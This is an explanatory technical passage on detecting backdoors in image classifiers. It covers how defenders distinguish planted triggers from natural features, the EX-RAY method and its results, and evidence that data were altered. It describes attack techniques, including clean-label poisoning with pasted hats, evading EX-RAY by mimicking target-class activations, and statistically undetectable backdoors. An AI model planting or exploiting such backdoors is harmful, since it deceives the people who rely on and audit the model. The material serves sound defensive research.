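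| How the tester removes the square | Changed predictions, poisoned data | Changed predictions, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the original pixels | 95% | 1% |
| Inpainting | 88% | 2% |
| Grey patch | 70% | 9% |

Restoring the original pixels gives the correct answer for both networks and confirms that the second one hardly uses the square. Covering the square with a grey patch underestimates its effect on the first network by about a quarter. It also changes 9 percent of the second network's predictions, mostly because of the patch itself. Inpainting is much more accurate than the grey patch for both networks.

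If the tester will use a saliency map to choose the pixels, the dry run should include that step. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the map located a small trigger almost perfectly, but the few trigger pixels outside the box were enough to keep the network from returning to the correct class. A defence such as Februus, which cuts out the region a saliency map highlights, could fail in the same way.

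## Telling a planted trigger from a natural feature

A feature can predict the label and change the network's output even if nobody planted it. Grass in pictures of cows can do both, as can a red square planted as a trigger. Measuring the correlation or removing the feature won't distinguish the two cases, because neither test depends on how the feature got into the data.

### Why the training data alone can't settle it

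Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can distinguish triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They object to the common view of poisoned images as outliers. Some statistical methods for removing outliers come with guarantees. These methods require some knowledge of the clean data, for instance that it roughly follows a Gaussian distribution, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

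To illustrate how a planted trigger can resemble a natural feature, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto varying numbers of cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to pictures from other classes shifted the networks' predictions towards "cat". Cats in hats are rare but believable, and all the labels are correct.

An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set predict "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, in which adding antlers to pictures from other classes made networks more likely to predict "deer".

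Suppose a photographer takes 100 pictures of cats in hats, and an attacker produces exactly the same 100 files by editing pictures of bareheaded cats. A program that reads only the files must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. This rules out a detector that works without assumptions, but it doesn't show that the attacks people actually use are undetectable, because real edits may leave traces. The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, although Khaddaj and colleagues expect that more careful editing could fix this.

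### What defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumptions behind them.

| Assumption | How the defence uses it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images form a separate group inside the network | It looks for outliers in the internal representation | The attacker designs the poisoned images to blend in |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | It searches for a pattern of that form that changes predictions | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
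| Poisoned images don't help a network classify clean ones | It drops images that don't help | The attacker uses correctly labelled images |
| Common natural features are enough for good accuracy | It trains a classifier that a few altered images can't sway | Accuracy also depends on rare features |

The last kind of defence can guarantee that a small number of altered images won't change the result. Suppose a defender splits the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images into 100 parts, trains a network on each and lets the networks vote. Each altered image can affect only one network. If 70 networks vote for "frog" and 30 for "aeroplane", an attacker has to change at least 20 votes, and so alter at least 20 images, to affect the result. The red-square attack altered 500, far more than this guarantee covers. Each network also learns from only 500 images, and those images may not include some of the rare features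 it needs.

Khaddaj and colleagues' defence looks for the strongest feature. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. This is a sensible way to find the most dangerous feature, but it doesn't determine whether anyone planted it. If tennis balls were the strongest feature, the defence would remove genuine photographs of tennis balls.

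### Natural triggers

In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels. They used statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance, then showed that the remaining patterns change models' predictions in predictable ways. The effects were more targeted than those of generic image corruption and carried over between network designs.

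Mandal and colleagues derived these patterns from the statistics of the dataset, without optimising them against any network. The patterns are therefore useful features that networks also use, and as far as anyone knows, nobody planted them. They seem to be weaker than typical planted triggers. According to a summary of the paper on the document site DocShare, the patterns move the target class into the network's top few predictions but don't consistently make it the first.

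Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, instead searched ordinary models for triggers resembling those in published attacks. They downloaded 54 models from trusted sources, 40 for images and 14 for text. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger it resembled, or changed the image no more than that trigger did. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Three existing backdoor scanners found 24, 53 and 65, all of them patches.

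One of these natural triggers, a patch that covers 0.9 percent of the image, makes a standard network assign 93.82 percent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to the same class. The next table shows average success rates for six kinds of natural trigger on 20 CIFAR-10 models. The rates include images from the target class, so the baseline is about 10 percent.

| Kind of trigger | Average success rate |
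|---|---|
| Half of another picture | 99.95% |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 86.4% |
| Reflection, as if in a window | 79.7% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% |

The first result is expected, since half of the picture now shows something else. The low rate for warping is more informative. If ordinary networks rarely respond consistently to a slight warp, a network that almost always does probably learned that response from altered data.

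An optimised patch may work because of a quirk of one network rather than a feature of the data. To test this, Tao and colleagues trained three networks on different random selections of 80 percent of CIFAR-10. Patches made for one network had success rates of 80.9 to 96.3 percent on the other two, so they did not depend on a quirk of that network. Tao and colleagues consider the dataset the main cause. But any two selections share about four fifths of their images, so a better test would include networks trained on a separate collection of images.

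Reese and colleagues found a clearer difference between natural and planted triggers. They optimised patches for clean and backdoored networks that classify traffic signs. Some of the patches for backdoored networks were copies of the planted trigger. Without these, success rates were similar for both kinds of network. No natural trigger about as small as the planted ones worked more than 80 percent of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

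A very reliable small trigger is therefore some evidence of planting. But 80 percent isn't a general limit, since one patch worked on 93.82 percent of ImageNet pictures. Many of the traffic-sign networks had also received adversarial training, which is meant to make networks less sensitive to deliberate changes in the image.

Attackers can also exploit a natural feature after training. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a network learns from aerial photographs that schools often have football pitches and military bases rarely do. Someone could build a pitch on a base so that the network mistakes it for a school. The pitch would be a deliberate trigger, even though nobody had tampered with the training data.

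### EX-RAY

Natural triggers cause false alarms in scanners that search a network for backdoors. A typical scanner looks for a small pattern that makes the network classify images from one class, the victim class, as another, the target class. It can find such a pattern in a clean network if the two classes are similar. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen et al., 2021) gives the example of a patch that resembles the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird. Adding the patch to hummingbird pictures makes a clean network classify 78 percent of them as juncos.

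EX-RAY takes a trigger from such a scanner and checks in five steps whether the trigger consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If so, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural.

1. Use a scanner to find a trigger that moves images from the victim class V to the target class T.
2. Take clean images from both classes and find the smallest set of internal activations that determines which class the network predicts. Swapping these activations between an image of V and an image of T should swap the predictions too.
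3. Do the same for images of V with and without the trigger.
4. Measure how much the two sets of activations overlap. If the overlap is large enough, the trigger is natural.
5. If it isn't, use each set in place of the other. If the swaps still change the predictions as intended more than 80 percent of the time, the trigger also counts as natural.

A mask M describes each set by giving every activation a number from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (swap it completely). Let g be the part of the network up to the chosen layer and h the rest. For an image v from class V and an image t from class T, the mask has to satisfy

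h(M · g(t) + (1 − M) · g(v)) = T

h(M · g(v) + (1 − M) · g(t)) = V

Both conditions matter because a trigger can work by suppressing the features of V instead of adding those of T. With M₁ from step 2 and M₂ from step 3, the trigger passes step 4 if

sum of min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(sum of M₁, sum of M₂)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. In a made-up example with five activations, let M₁ be (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2). A trigger with M₂ = (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0.1, 0) has an overlap of 1.6 out of 1.7, or 94 percent, so it looks natural. A trigger with M₂ = (0, 0.1, 1, 0.6, 0) has an overlap of only 0.1 out of 1.7, or 6 percent, so it looks planted.

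Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on a few ImageNet networks and on networks from the competition run by TrojAI, a research programme that Reese and colleagues describe. They let the ABS scanner search for fairly large triggers, so that it would miss few backdoors but raise many false alarms.

| Networks and type of trigger | Backdoored networks flagged, before and after EX-RAY | Clean networks flagged, before and after EX-RAY |
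|---|---|---|
| Round 2, patch | 254, 198 of 276 | 218, 19 of 552 |
| Round 2, colour filter | 260, 204 of 276 | 293, 32 of 552 |
| Round 3, patch | 235, 200 of 252 | 208, 46 of 504 |
| Round 3, colour filter | 213, 149 of 252 | 334, 39 of 504 |
| Round 4, patch | 137, 105 of 143 | 355, 53 of 504 |
| Round 4, colour filter | 331, 242 of 361 | 376, 46 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7, 7 of 7 | 7, 0 of 17 |

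EX-RAY removed 78 to 100 percent of the false alarms but also discarded up to 30 percent of the backdoors that ABS had found. It therefore separates most planted triggers from natural ones in these collections.

The chance that a flagged network is backdoored depends on how common backdoors are. If 1 in 100 networks had one, then at the rates for patches in round 2, a flagged network would have about a 2 percent chance of being backdoored with ABS alone and about a 17 percent chance with EX-RAY.

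Liu and colleagues examined two failures of EX-RAY. In one clean network, the victim and target classes were so similar that an arbitrary small change to an image switched the prediction from one to the other. The change didn't resemble the features that distinguish the classes, so EX-RAY misclassified it as a planted trigger. In a backdoored network, EX-RAY misclassified the planted trigger, a red polygon, as a natural feature because one of the main differences between the two classes was a red or white border.

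An attacker could cause the second kind of failure on purpose, for instance by choosing antlers as the trigger for "deer". Liu and colleagues also trained a backdoored network to produce similar activations for triggered images and images of the target class. At one setting, EX-RAY could detect this network only by also flagging 65 percent of clean networks, but the network's accuracy on clean images had dropped from 89 to 82 percent.

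EX-RAY tests whether a trigger is typical of the target class, which is often a good clue to whether someone planted it, but not proof. For example, few cats wear hats, so a hat isn't one of the features that usually distinguish cats from dogs. EX-RAY would probably flag a hat as planted, even if the cats really wore hats in unedited photos. It could also miss a pasted hat if many cats in the tester's sample wear one, or if the network represents hats with the same activations as whiskers and ears.

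### Evidence that someone planted the feature

To find out where a feature came from, a tester can look for the original images, check the labels, and train another network on trusted data. The table shows the expected results in four cases.

| Case | Feature missing from the original images? | Labels contradict the content? | Network trained on trusted data ignores the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
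| Red square with false labels | Yes | Yes, in about 450 of 500 images | Yes |
| Hats pasted onto cats | Yes | No | Probably |
| Cats photographed in hats | No | No | Probably, if such cats are rare in the trusted data |
| Tennis balls in ImageNet | No | No | No |

The only way to tell the pasted hats from the real ones is to compare the training images with the originals. If the hats appear only in the training copies, a person or program added them. This is the most direct evidence of alteration, but it doesn't prove bad intent, since a picture archive might stamp its logo on every file. Matching originals don't rule out an attack, because the attacker may have uploaded the altered pictures as the originals, or chosen genuine pictures that already contained the trigger and changed only their labels.

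Sometimes the tester has the model but doesn't know what data it was trained on. *idSCD* (2026) presents a way to test whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, using the accidental correlations that the dataset leaves in the model. This can help the tester work out which images to inspect, but it doesn't show whether anyone altered them.

False labels are strong evidence of a planted trigger if they cluster on images with the feature. If 1 percent of labels are wrong by accident, about 5 of 500 images with a red square should have wrong labels. Chance can't explain 450, although a faulty labelling program that reacts to red squares could. The absence of false labels proves little, because clean-label attacks work without them. The tester also has to decide what counts as false. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a picture of a dog with a ball could correctly be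 labelled "tennis ball".

If its training data are trusted, the clean network used as a control in the image test can also help show whether a feature was planted. Khaddaj and colleagues expect a network trained without poisoned images to rarely give the attacker's answer on triggered images, and would consider it already compromised if it gave that answer often. If only the suspicious network responds to the feature, the cause is in its data or training. When both respond, as they would to a tennis ball, the suspicious data aren't needed to explain the effect, though an attacker could still exploit it.

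It is best to train several matching networks of each kind, because a difference between just two can come from harmless choices or from harmless differences in the data, for instance if the trusted collection contains no cats in hats. Reese and colleagues found that the clean networks that scanners most often flagged by mistake tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean networks. In one round of text classification, half of these networks had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets.

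How a network responds to repair is a weaker clue to whether a trigger was planted. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks to ignore the triggers that a scanner had found. After retraining, the average trigger size the scanner needed rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored networks, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. The clean networks also lost more accuracy. This makes sense if natural triggers share features that the network needs to classify ordinary images, but ten networks are too few to base a test on.

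Comparing the networks' weights can't always reveal a backdoor. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed that a malicious trainer can backdoor a large class of networks so that they are statistically almost indistinguishable from honestly trained ones, even to someone who can see every weight. Unlike a red-square trigger, their backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs. A tester who suspects a particular pattern can therefore still add it to images and compare how the two networks respond.
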